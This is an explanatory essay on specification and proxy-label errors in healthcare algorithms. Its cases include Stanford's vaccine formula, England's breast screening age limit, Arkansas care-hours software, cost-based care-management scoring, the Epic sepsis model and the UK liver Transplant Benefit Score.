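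Wright, Nelson and colleagues also note that a drug's route of administration often serves as a proxy for the reason a patient takes it. A rule about smoking needs to find people who take varenicline to quit, but prescriptions seldom record the reason in a form software can use. If they did, several of these rules could have checked it directly. The researchers think recording the reason this way would be useful but hard to achieve.

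Value sets are also used for purposes other than alerts. During the Covid-19 pandemic, one organisation offered early vaccination to people with weakened immune systems, including those on long-term steroids. Its software also counted steroid injections into painful joints, though the drug mostly stays in the joint and has little effect on the immune system.

### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford's hospitals used a points formula to choose which staff would receive the first 5,000 vaccine doses. The goal was to protect the staff at greatest risk, but the formula selected only seven of about 1,300 residents, the doctors in training who do much of the bedside work. Residents protested in the hospital, and some pointed out that senior doctors who had worked from home since March were on the list.

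Eileen Guo and Karen Hao published the formula in MIT Technology Review a few days later. It added up three groups of points, to a maximum of 3.48:

- Points for age rose steadily with each year, with extra points for anyone over 65 or under 25.
- Points for the job carried the most weight. They depended on how common Covid-19 was among staff in the same role and the same department, and on the role's share of all the tests that the medical centre had carried out.
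- The remaining points came from California's guidelines on who should be vaccinated first.

Residents scored low on age because most are in their late twenties or early thirties. They also lost points for their jobs because they had no single assigned location to enter into the formula. A resident might spend one month in intensive care and the next in the emergency department. According to Caroline Chen of ProPublica, a chief resident told colleagues that this had put them at a disadvantage. Residents did get points for being in the state guidelines' highest-priority group, but evidently too few to make up the difference.

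As far as anyone has shown, the algorithm added up the points exactly as its designers had specified, although an administrator told the protesters that it "clearly didn't work right". The fault was a conceptualization error with two parts. The formula gave no points for a missing location, even though a missing location meant that a resident worked in many departments, often the most dangerous ones. It also used infections among staff as a proxy for exposure to infected patients, so a colleague who caught the virus at a family dinner raised a department's score as much as one who caught it on a ward.

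A person drawing up the list by hand would have been very unlikely to leave out nearly all the residents, whatever the formula recommended. Counting the residents on the list would have revealed the problem, even to someone who didn't understand the formula. Stanford apologised and promised to revise the plan.

### What does "up to 70" mean?

Everyone agreed afterwards that the result at Stanford was wrong. But in England's breast screening programme, officials announced a computer failure and then could not agree on what the computer should have been doing.

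The programme began in 1988 and later covered women "aged 50–70", with an X-ray every three years. Many of the X-ray machines are in mobile units that visit each area once every three years, so the software invites women in batches, usually grouped by family doctor's practice. It selects them by year of birth, so a woman counts as 50 from 1 January of the year she turns 50.

If the unit visits a woman's area in the year she turns 50, she receives seven invitations, one every three years until the year she turns 68. She may be only 67 at the last one if her birthday comes late in the year. The next visit comes in the year she turns 71, and the software leaves her out. A woman in another area, where the visit falls in the year she turns 52, also receives seven invitations, but her last comes in the year she turns 70.

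The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018), which the government commissioned, reports that no official document defined "70". It could have meant the year in which a woman turns 70, or the whole time until her 71st birthday. By 2004, screening units may already have been stopping at different ages. In November 2013, a new national specification called for units to invite women within 36 months of their previous screening "until they reach the age of 71". Under that wording, the woman last screened at 67 should have had an eighth invitation at 70.

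Nobody seems to have intended this change. The Review found no ministerial decision behind the new sentence, no announcement to screening units and no change to the software. Letters to women still said that those who would be 70 or over in three years would not automatically be invited.

The discrepancy came to light after a new computer system made it easier to see how old women were when they were invited. In October 2017 Public Health England, the agency that advised on screening, issued guidance that repeated the 2013 definition and told units to use their backup checks to catch anyone overdue. Public Health England's *Internal PHE investigation into the national breast screening incident of 2018* (2018) explains that the checks could not do this in most units. The software contained code for AgeX, a research trial testing whether to extend screening to slightly younger and older women,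 and this code blocked the extra invitations in 67 of the 80 local services.

On 2 May 2018 the Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, announced a serious failure in the breast screening programme. The Independent Breast Screening Review later concluded that the software had broadly worked as designed, although Hunt's advisers had told him that the trial's computer algorithm was to blame. Nearly half a million women had seemed to be affected, but the review found that about 5,000 had missed an invitation they should have had over nine years. Most of those cases came from mistakes in entering details by hand into two awkward systems, or from delays that gradually lengthened the gap between screenings until a woman was too old for the next one.

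Public Health England put the figure at over 120,000 women. The estimates differ so widely mainly because they measure the programme against different specifications. Public Health England used the 2013 wording, by which the system had failed. The Review gave more weight to how the programme had always run. It said "there was no incident" if the 2013 document had neither changed policy nor given women a reasonable expectation of another screening. The announcement had also applied the 2013 wording retroactively, to women due for screening as far back as 2009.

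Studies had looked at screening for women of roughly 50 to 70, but Public Health England knew of no evidence favouring invitations from 49 to 67 over those from 52 to 70. The goal was also too vague to show which version was correct. In its response to the Review, the UK Government kept the 2013 limit for the time being and expressed it as 70 years and 364 days.

### Care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled and elderly people wash, dress and eat, so they can live at home instead of in an institution. For about 17 years, state nurses visited each person and used their professional judgement to set the weekly hours of care. In January 2016 the state gave the decision to an algorithm. A nurse still visited and asked 286 questions, but software now sorted the person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours, from 6 to 81 a week. Chief Justice Kemp (2017)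 noted in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* that a nurse who thought the result was wrong could not move anyone to another group.

By May 2016 the change had cut care hours for 47% of people in the programme and raised them for 43%. Louella Jones, who had cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis and a heart condition, went from 40 hours a week to 19. She told a court that she had sat in soiled clothing and gone without food because she could not prepare meals.

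Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas who represented people whose hours were cut, kept a list of what he called "algorithmic absurdities". In one, an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. The answer was literally true, but it defeated the purpose of the question, which was to find out how much help the person needed. The Guardian's *What happened when a ‘wildly irrational’ algorithm made crucial healthcare decisions* (2021) describes a similar case in which an assessor marked a man with two amputations as having no mobility problem because he could get around in a wheelchair.

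In both cases a person gave the over-literal answer, not the software. Under the old system, a nurse who wrote "no foot problems" would still have seen the missing foot when she set the hours, but the new system set them from her answers alone. It is unclear whether the foot question changed the patient's hours, because the algorithm used only about 60 of the answers.

The software also had faults of its own. The new system cut care from 46 hours a week to 35 for Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old who was bedridden with advanced dementia and fed through a tube. At a 2016 trial, Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, who invented the method, worked through her assessment and found that the state's software had put her in too mild a category, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). The Markup (2020) reported that the litigation revealed the software's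 supplier had not properly accounted for diabetes or cerebral palsy.

The cerebral palsy fault was clearly a build error. It gave hundreds of people the wrong result, mostly too few hours, and the company admitted it. The diabetes fault is harder to classify, because the company had used a version of the algorithm that left diabetes out, which New York also used. Fries estimated that the omission had counted against about 19% of people in the programme. He thought the version with diabetes fitted Arkansas slightly better, but he would not call the other one an error. As with breast screening, whether it was an error depends on which version the state meant to adopt. State officials were poorly placed to say. *ARChoices*, a Legal Aid of Arkansas fact sheet for people in the programme, reports that the head of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they did not understand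 the algorithm.

Even if the algorithm had been built without errors, Jones might not have received enough help. Fries told The Guardian that his method divides the available care as fairly as possible by working out how much one group should receive relative to another. It does not calculate how many hours people need. Arkansas chose the hours, and later admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind them. If the state's goal was to share out a limited budget, the algorithm may have served it reasonably well. But people relied on the programme to keep them safely at home, and nothing in the specification guaranteed that.

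The state said it made the change because leaving the decision to nurses invited favouritism and arbitrary results. Clinicians' judgements do vary for no good reason, as Goldberg's psychologists showed, but the people whose hours fell said the state had produced no evidence of such bias, and Arkansas did not regularly keep figures on whose hours had changed. The state also left no room for exceptional cases, the equivalent of a broken leg. Fries said he had advised officials to let staff adjust the results and to phase in cuts gradually, and that they ignored him. By De Liban's count, only nine of the 196 people who appealed at one stage succeeded, mostly on procedural grounds.

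According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, a state judge barred Arkansas from using the method in May 2018 because the public notice had not explained how significant the change was. The ruling did not depend on whether the hours were right. The state then adopted a new rule, the judge lifted the ban, and the Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the state's appeal as moot (Womack, 2019, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*).

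A similar dispute continues in Nebraska, which recently adopted a tool for assessing disabled people's level of need from interRAI, the research network behind the Arkansas method. In *Families say Nebraska's new tool to assess disabilities doesn't match loved ones' lives*, Reyes (2026) reported relatives' objections to the tool's results. In *Advocates of Nebraska's 'most vulnerable' call on Pillen to pause funding cuts*, Gonzalez (2026) reported that advocates asked the governor in August 2026 to pause funding cuts while a contractor reviewed the tool.

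## What happens when a model predicts the wrong outcome accurately?

Once journalists had published Stanford's vaccine formula, anyone could see which points residents were missing. A prediction model seldom contains a line that shows the mistake so directly. It learns to reproduce the recorded values of its target variable, called labels, even if they differ from the outcome that clinicians care about. Standard accuracy tests don't reveal the difference, because they compare the predictions with more labels of the same kind.

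### An error that more data does not remove

For any patient, the label is the sum of two parts:

```
label = true outcome + error
```

Suppose a hospital wants to know how much care each patient will need next year, but trains a model to predict spending. Even if the model predicts spending perfectly, its estimate of need is wrong by the difference between what the hospital spends on a patient and what the patient needs. This difference is positive for a patient who has an unnecessary scan and negative for one who misses an appointment.

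The model's prediction is roughly the average label among patients with similar records, which equals their average true outcome plus the average error in their labels. Accidental errors cancel out over enough patients. An error with the same average for everyone doesn't matter much either if the hospital only wants to rank patients, because it shifts every prediction equally.

Error is a serious problem when its average differs between groups. In the invented example below, patients in group B need more care than patients in group A but have trouble getting it, so the hospital spends $2,000 less on them than they need.

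| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average care needed | $8,000 | $9,000 |
| Average error | $0 | −$2,000 |
| Average label (spending) | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| Model's estimate from 100 records per group | $7,000 to $9,000 | $6,000 to $8,000 |
| Model's estimate from 10,000 records per group | $7,900 to $8,100 | $6,900 to $7,100 |
| Model's estimate from 1,000,000 records per group | $7,990 to $8,010 | $6,990 to $7,010 |

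The last three rows show where the estimate would fall about 95% of the time if individual costs had a standard deviation of $5,000. With 100 records per group, the model would correctly rank group B as needier about 8% of the time, by chance. With 10,000, it would almost never do so, because the extra data narrows the estimate around the wrong answer.

Deleting patients' group labels from the records does not solve this. Other items, such as past spending, may still carry the error. If two patients have the same expected spending, the model gives them the same score, even though the one from group B needs $2,000 more care.

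### Cost in place of need

Something very similar happened in American care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, with records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for enrolment and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

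The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but did not use race. It was meant to find people with complex health needs, but it was trained to predict total medical spending in the following year.

The score predicted spending well for both groups. Among patients with the median score, care later cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. A health system that checked only these numbers would have found little sign of bias.

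The researchers then compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 among White patients. Measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar also indicated that Black patients were sicker at a given score, with more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

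The reason was that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including problems with transport, jobs and childcare that keep poorer patients from appointments, discrimination by doctors, and distrust of the health system. All of these lower spending without making anyone less ill, so they lowered the score.

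To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, one at a time, until the patients on either side were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A better algorithm would probably not reach 46.5%, because the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year the algorithm was meant to predict. A second experiment gives a more realistic idea of what a new label can do. The researchers trained three models that differed only in their target variable.

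| Target variable | Share of all costs in the top-scoring 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top-scoring 3% | Black patients in the top-scoring 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted the other models' targets reasonably well, so a developer comparing them on overall accuracy might see little reason to prefer one over another. But the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group was nearly twice as high under the third model as under the first.

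Doctors made the final choice for most patients, but they corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If patients had been picked at random from those with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health instead would have raised it to 26.9%.

The developer's choice of cost was understandable. The programmes are meant partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries also compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost. Cost might even be a good target variable if saving money were the only goal, but the programmes do not reduce spending overall. They mainly prevent medical crises, and they increase spending on things such as primary care.

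A count of chronic conditions also has errors, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses on record. If Black patients had less access to care, some of their illness would be missing from the records, and the true gap would be larger than the study found.

When the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 insured patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then kept the same data and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build further improvements into a later version of the product.

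Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that bias from a badly measured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. In this case, the researchers could detect it only because they had the same patients' scores, bills and medical records, and few people outside a health system get all three.

### Asking patients instead of radiologists

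A different choice of label can also reduce a disparity. In *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, Mullainathan contrasts the care-management algorithm with a project on knee osteoarthritis. Radiologists grade the disease's severity from X-rays, using a scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. This gap would appear if the grade missed some kinds of damage, though many researchers had concluded that the extra pain came from outside the knee, perhaps from stress.

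The easiest model to build would reproduce the radiologists' grades. According to slides from the US National Academies, every hospital's imaging system holds X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, but X-rays paired with a record of the patient's pain are much harder to find. A model trained on the grades would miss whatever the radiologists missed, yet still look accurate when tested against those grades.

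Mullainathan, Obermeyer and three colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict the pain that patients reported. The network's only input was the X-ray, so it could not use a patient's income or stress unless they showed up in the image. The radiologists' grade accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black and other patients, and the network's score accounted for 43%, which suggests that much of the pain the grade left unexplained came from the knee.

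This could affect treatment, because surgeons are more likely to replace knees that have worse grades. Among Black patients, 11% of knees had both severe pain and a severe grade. When the researchers used the network's score instead of the grade, and kept the total number of knees rated severe the same, the figure rose to 22%.

Pain is also an imperfect label. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not tell which X-ray features it used. They had no evidence on whether surgery would help the additional patients. Still, the project shows that a model can find something experts have overlooked, which it could not have done if its labels had been the experts' opinions.

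### Pneumonia patients with asthma

Spending differs from illness, and a radiologist's grade differs from a patient's pain. Even a label based on death involves choices, such as the five-year cap on survival in the UK's liver allocation score. Eran Tal, a philosopher of science at McGill University, identifies another problem that remains when a hospital records every death correctly. Tal calls it target specification bias, a mismatch between the target variable as measured and as decision makers define it, in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023).

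The main example comes from the mid-1990s, when Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was on a team that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Doctors could then admit the high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. Caruana's neural network had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.86. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who has the outcome higher than a random patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

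The team also used the same data to train a model that produced readable rules. One rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The doctors the team consulted knew the likely reason. They treated patients with asthma more aggressively, often admitting them directly to intensive care, so these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

Some invented death rates show what went wrong:

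| | Patients with asthma | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Under the care they actually received | 5% (intensive care) | 10% (ordinary ward) |
| If everyone received ordinary ward care | 15% | 10% |

A model trained on hospital records correctly predicts the first row, but a doctor deciding whom to admit needs something like the second. The 15% is a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened if the patients had received different care. If the hospital sent people with asthma home because the model put their risk at 5%, it would take away the treatment that had kept their risk so low.

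Tal points out that data from more patients at the same hospital would not have exposed the mistake, because the doctors there would have kept treating asthma the same way. A general-purpose fairness test that compares the model's performance across groups would not have exposed it either. The team found the mistake because one of the models was readable and because they asked people who knew how the hospital treated asthma. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could have found it by reading that model.

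Tal distinguishes this problem from the use of a proxy such as cost. Developers can often replace a bad proxy with a better label, but the pneumonia team already had the right quantity, death. No hospital can record the death rate under care it did not give, so somebody has to estimate it. Tal recommends treating the problem as physicists treat atomic clocks. The official definition of a second refers to a caesium atom free from all outside influence, which no laboratory can achieve, so physicists estimate how far each clock departs from that ideal and report the remaining uncertainty. Developers would similarly state which conditions they want to hold equal, estimate how real care differed from them, and report accuracy with a margin of error.

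The pneumonia model met its specification, which was to predict real outcomes accurately. But the hospital wanted to decide who needed a bed, and a correct forecast of deaths under existing care did not show this.

The comparison with clocks has a practical limit, because physicists can change the conditions around a clock and see what happens, but a hospital can't withhold intensive care from people with asthma to find out how many die. If every such patient goes to intensive care, the records contain no direct evidence of what would happen without it, and any estimate depends heavily on medical knowledge and assumptions.

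### When acting on a prediction makes it come true

In the pneumonia case, doctors' habits had shaped the labels before the model existed. A model in use can also change the care patients receive, and so affect whether its predictions come true.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. Because radiotherapy has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients it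 was helping most.

Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, with these invented results:

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours: alive at six months | 60 (treated) | 60 (treated) |
| Fast-growing tumours: alive at six months | 40 (treated) | 25 (untreated) |
| Total deaths | 100 | 115 |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The model ranked patients with fast-growing tumours as less likely to survive. Without treatment, the gap in survival between them and the other patients widened, so the model's AUC improved even though fifteen more people died. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model was performing better.

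A model's AUC can also fall because the model helps patients. Suppose it identifies people at high risk of a heart attack, and doctors begin giving them an effective drug that nobody received before. The drug prevents some of the predicted heart attacks, so the high-risk group's outcomes become more like everyone else's and the AUC falls. The hospital might then withdraw a model that was saving lives. To interpret a change in AUC, the hospital has to know which patients doctors treated before they used the model, and whether the model directs treatment towards patients with good or bad prospects.

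A model is well calibrated when its predicted rates match the actual rates, so that 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatment, it has made no difference to outcomes. Either doctors treat each group as they did before, or the treatment they changed has no effect. In the radiotherapy example, calibration does change, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 25% survive.

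The proofs cover a deliberately simple situation, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and doctors who previously treated either everyone or no one. The researchers do not report a hospital where this has happened. But the conditions are plausible, because doctors already use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer to avoid giving seemingly futile treatment to patients with a poor outlook. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, the researchers found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

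Withholding treatment also removes the evidence that could correct the model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical rule that denies an artificial lung (ECMO) to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival, including some who have had a stem-cell transplant. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital will not find out, because none of them receives it.

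Comparing patients' outcomes before and after a model is introduced may help, but other things also change over time. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives the model to some clinicians and not others, then compares their patients' outcomes.

### The Epic sepsis model

A model can also predict the right outcome too late to be useful. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before their staff notice it. Epic Systems, which makes electronic record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a regularly updated score from 0 to 100.

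The first version's inputs included antibiotics. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at two o'clock and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The score rises a few minutes later, partly because of the order. At four o'clock the patient's test results meet the formal definition of sepsis. An evaluation would count this as a correct prediction made nearly two hours in advance, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis when the score rose.

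Independent tests of the first version gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) summarise the main studies. One from 2021 found an AUC of 0.63. At that study's alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A 2024 study by Kamran and colleagues tested the effect of timing. The AUC was 0.62 over the whole hospital stay, but it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they kept only the scores from before treatment began. The highest figure, 0.83, came from a study that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes.

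Epic released a second version in 2022. Its developers tried to fix the earlier problems, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data. In August 2025 the company reported that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

The new version of the sepsis model is better than the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. When the investigators counted only warnings that came before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test (a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis), the new version's AUC was still between 0.80 and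 0.90. Its correct warnings came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the health system.

Dutta and colleagues tested the second version on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals, where clinicians could not see the scores. The AUC was 0.89 and did not fall when they excluded scores generated after the first order for cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they used only scores generated before the first lactate test, although another measure of accuracy improved. The new version therefore seems to rely much less on doctors' suspicions than the old one, but perhaps not in every respect.

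False alarms remain common. Wong and colleagues evaluated the model once per visit and found that, at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis. For alerts about sepsis in the next 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each real case. The score needed to catch 60% of cases also varied from 14 in one health system to 37 in another, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold.

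The results also depend on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions to the same Mass General Brigham visits. They found 5,832 cases with the definition most common in research, which was also used to train the model, and the model's AUC was 0.89. A public-health definition gave 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85, and the definition behind hospital quality reports gave 2,366 cases and an AUC of 0.94.

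The research definition still depends on clinicians' decisions, because it requires an order for cultures and at least two doses of antibiotics. If a patient has sepsis that nobody recognises or treats, the patient is labelled as not having sepsis, and a correct warning from the model counts as a false alarm. An alert would be most valuable for these patients, but neither study could measure how many of them the model finds.

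An alert can also help create its own label by prompting a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this may have made the model look more accurate in their study, where clinicians were receiving its alerts. They think the effect was small because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. The similar AUC at Mass General Brigham, where the scores were hidden, supports their view.

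None of this establishes whether the alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that links Epic's model to fewer deaths, which found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced the alerts. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff watching for sepsis began to record milder cases, the death rate among recorded cases would have fallen even if the same number of people died.

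## How did the UK's liver allocation score come to favour older patients?

Death is much easier to record than sepsis, but anyone who trains a model to predict survival must still choose how many years of survival to count. In the UK's liver transplant system, the developers counted only the first five years, and this changed which patients got priority.

Until 2018, the UK offered each liver from a deceased donor to the transplant centre for the donor's area, and the centre ranked its own patients by need, usually measured by UKELD, a formula based on a few blood tests. In November 2013, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, set up a working group to look for a better system. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group's task was to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the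 longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. A year later the group recommended ranking patients by transplant benefit, which is how long a patient can expect to live with a particular liver minus how long they can expect to live without a transplant.

The new system, the National Liver Offering Scheme, began on 20 March 2018. When a liver becomes available, software calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each adult on the national list with a compatible blood group and weight. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and if the surgeons decline it, the offer passes to the next patient.

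Some livers bypass the score. Patients in immediate danger come first, and a random tenth of the remaining livers go to people with conditions that the score doesn't cover. Livers from donors declared dead because their hearts stopped, rather than because of brain death, still go to local centres, which choose the recipients themselves.

### Why the counting stops at five years

The score comes from two statistical models, one for survival on the waiting list and one for survival after a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021, defines it as the difference between their predictions over five years:

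```
score = days lived with this liver − days lived without a transplant
        (counting only the next five years)
```

Both predictions cover only five years, so neither can exceed 1,826 days. A patient who would live for 40 years after the operation counts the same as one who would die just after the fifth anniversary.

In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the developers' practical reason for this limit, which was that five years of follow-up data were readily available and longer follow-up was not. The original models used data on patients who joined the list or had a transplant between 2006 and 2012, and the developers extracted the records in mid-2014, so no patient could have had more than about eight and a half years of follow-up.

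Predicting survival without a transplant was even harder, because nobody can observe how long a transplant recipient would have lived without the new liver. Doctors had generally given livers to the sickest patients, who therefore left the waiting-list data when their risk of death was highest. As a result, the data understated the danger of waiting. The statisticians compensated by giving more weight to similar patients who had stayed on the list. But few people are still waiting after two years, so the records contained very little evidence about years three to five.

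### What the limit does to the ranking

In 2024, researchers applied the score to the records of 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, combined with representative synthetic data. Patients aged 60 or over and patients aged 25 to 49 were equally ill by UKELD (median 56 in each group), but their predicted survival was very different.

| Median predicted survival in the next five years | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
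|---|---|---|
| With a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Difference | 1,336 days | 712 days |

The median scores in the study were 1,317 for the older patients and 706 for the younger ones. These differ slightly from the last row because subtracting two medians does not give exactly the median difference. By either calculation, the older patients' predicted benefit was nearly twice as large.

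Older patients lead by 624 days in the table. Of these, 598 come from their shorter predicted survival without a transplant and only 26 from predicted survival with one. About 85% of patients live for at least five years after a liver transplant, and the score gives all of them the same 1,826 days, so predictions of survival with a transplant vary little. For the middle half of the younger group, they ran from 1,525 to 1,614 days, while predictions without a transplant ran from 448 to 1,164.

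The score subtracts a patient's predicted survival without a transplant from their predicted survival with one. Because predicted survival with a transplant is almost the same for everyone, the score ranks patients mostly by how soon they would die without one. Narayanan and colleagues find this ironic, because accounting for survival after the operation was supposed to be the new scheme's main advantage over the old one. The quality of the donor liver probably has little effect on the ranking either, since it is used only to predict survival with a transplant.

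Now suppose the developers had been able to count for 20 years. The figures below are invented.

| Invented average survival in the next 20 years | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| With a transplant | 3,500 days | 5,500 days |
| Without a transplant | 300 days | 1,500 days |
| Difference | 3,200 days | 4,000 days |

The younger patients now rank first by 800 days, even though both groups' first five years can stay the same. This is target specification bias, because the developers wanted to measure life gained but counted only the part within five years. But the new order depends on the invented figures. If younger patients could expect 2,500 days without a transplant instead of 1,500, the older group would lead again.

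A longer horizon also would not settle who should get the next liver, because the score compares having a transplant now with never having one. A patient who can expect to live for 861 days has a fair chance of another offer, while one who can expect 263 days may not. That is a good argument for ranking patients by need, which the old system already did within each centre.

The Edinburgh results also do not establish how much older and younger patients differ in need. The researchers found that older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for a transplant, while many younger patients would have needed a UKELD above 60. But UKELD takes no account of age, so two patients with the same result may not be in equal danger. In NHS Blood and Transplant's records for 2018–19, 7% of patients aged 60 or over died on the list or became too ill for a transplant,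 compared with 3% of those aged 17 to 49. Older patients therefore faced a higher risk even under a score that favoured them. It is less certain that the models estimated that risk accurately, because they had little data beyond two years.

### Warnings from patients

A patient group pointed out the problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began, writing in its official feedback that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". It also objected that the proposed score did not account for how a long wait affects a young person's career and family life.

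Narayanan and colleagues, who reprint the comment, found no clear explanation of why the developers kept the limit. They suggest the developers may not have realised how strongly it would affect younger patients. Public information about the scheme focused on the 28 facts about donor and patient that go into the score. Someone reading that list would see that age was included, but could not tell whether being young helped or hurt without knowing what the models were predicting and over what period.

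A Financial Times investigation, summarised by Narayanan and colleagues, brought the problem to wider public attention in November 2023. It centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, who found out by accident that the score existed. When she asked the health service how it worked, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She then found an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist. With it, she could see how heavily the score counted against younger patients without needing to understand the models' internal workings.

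Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant rejected the suggestion that young adults could not get a liver through the score. It said that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver because the score ranked them first in the country, and another 285 had received one by other routes.

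Those figures disprove the claim that it was impossible. They don't show whether younger patients had a fair chance, because they leave out how many were waiting. The other routes can also involve a riskier organ. Local centres can give livers from donors whose hearts have stopped to whichever patient they choose, but these livers are about twice as likely to fail, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's allocation policy. *NLOS*, a response from PSC Support, a charity for people with the bile-duct disease PSC, calls this local allocation a lifeline for some patients with the disease. Doctors typically diagnose PSC in people in their twenties or thirties.

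### Too few livers for cancer patients

A separate fault in the scheme affected people with liver cancer. When NHS Blood and Transplant simulated the original score on 1,194 patients from 2018–19, cancer patients made up 21% of the list but ranked first for only 5% of donors. In practice they received 12% of the transplants, because the patient ranked first does not always get the liver.

The developers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer. Together, the models predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. Like the pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective, they made a group of patients seem safer than doctors would expect. But each liver model could look reasonable by itself, so finding the mistake required running the same patients through both and comparing the results, rather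 than just reading the models.

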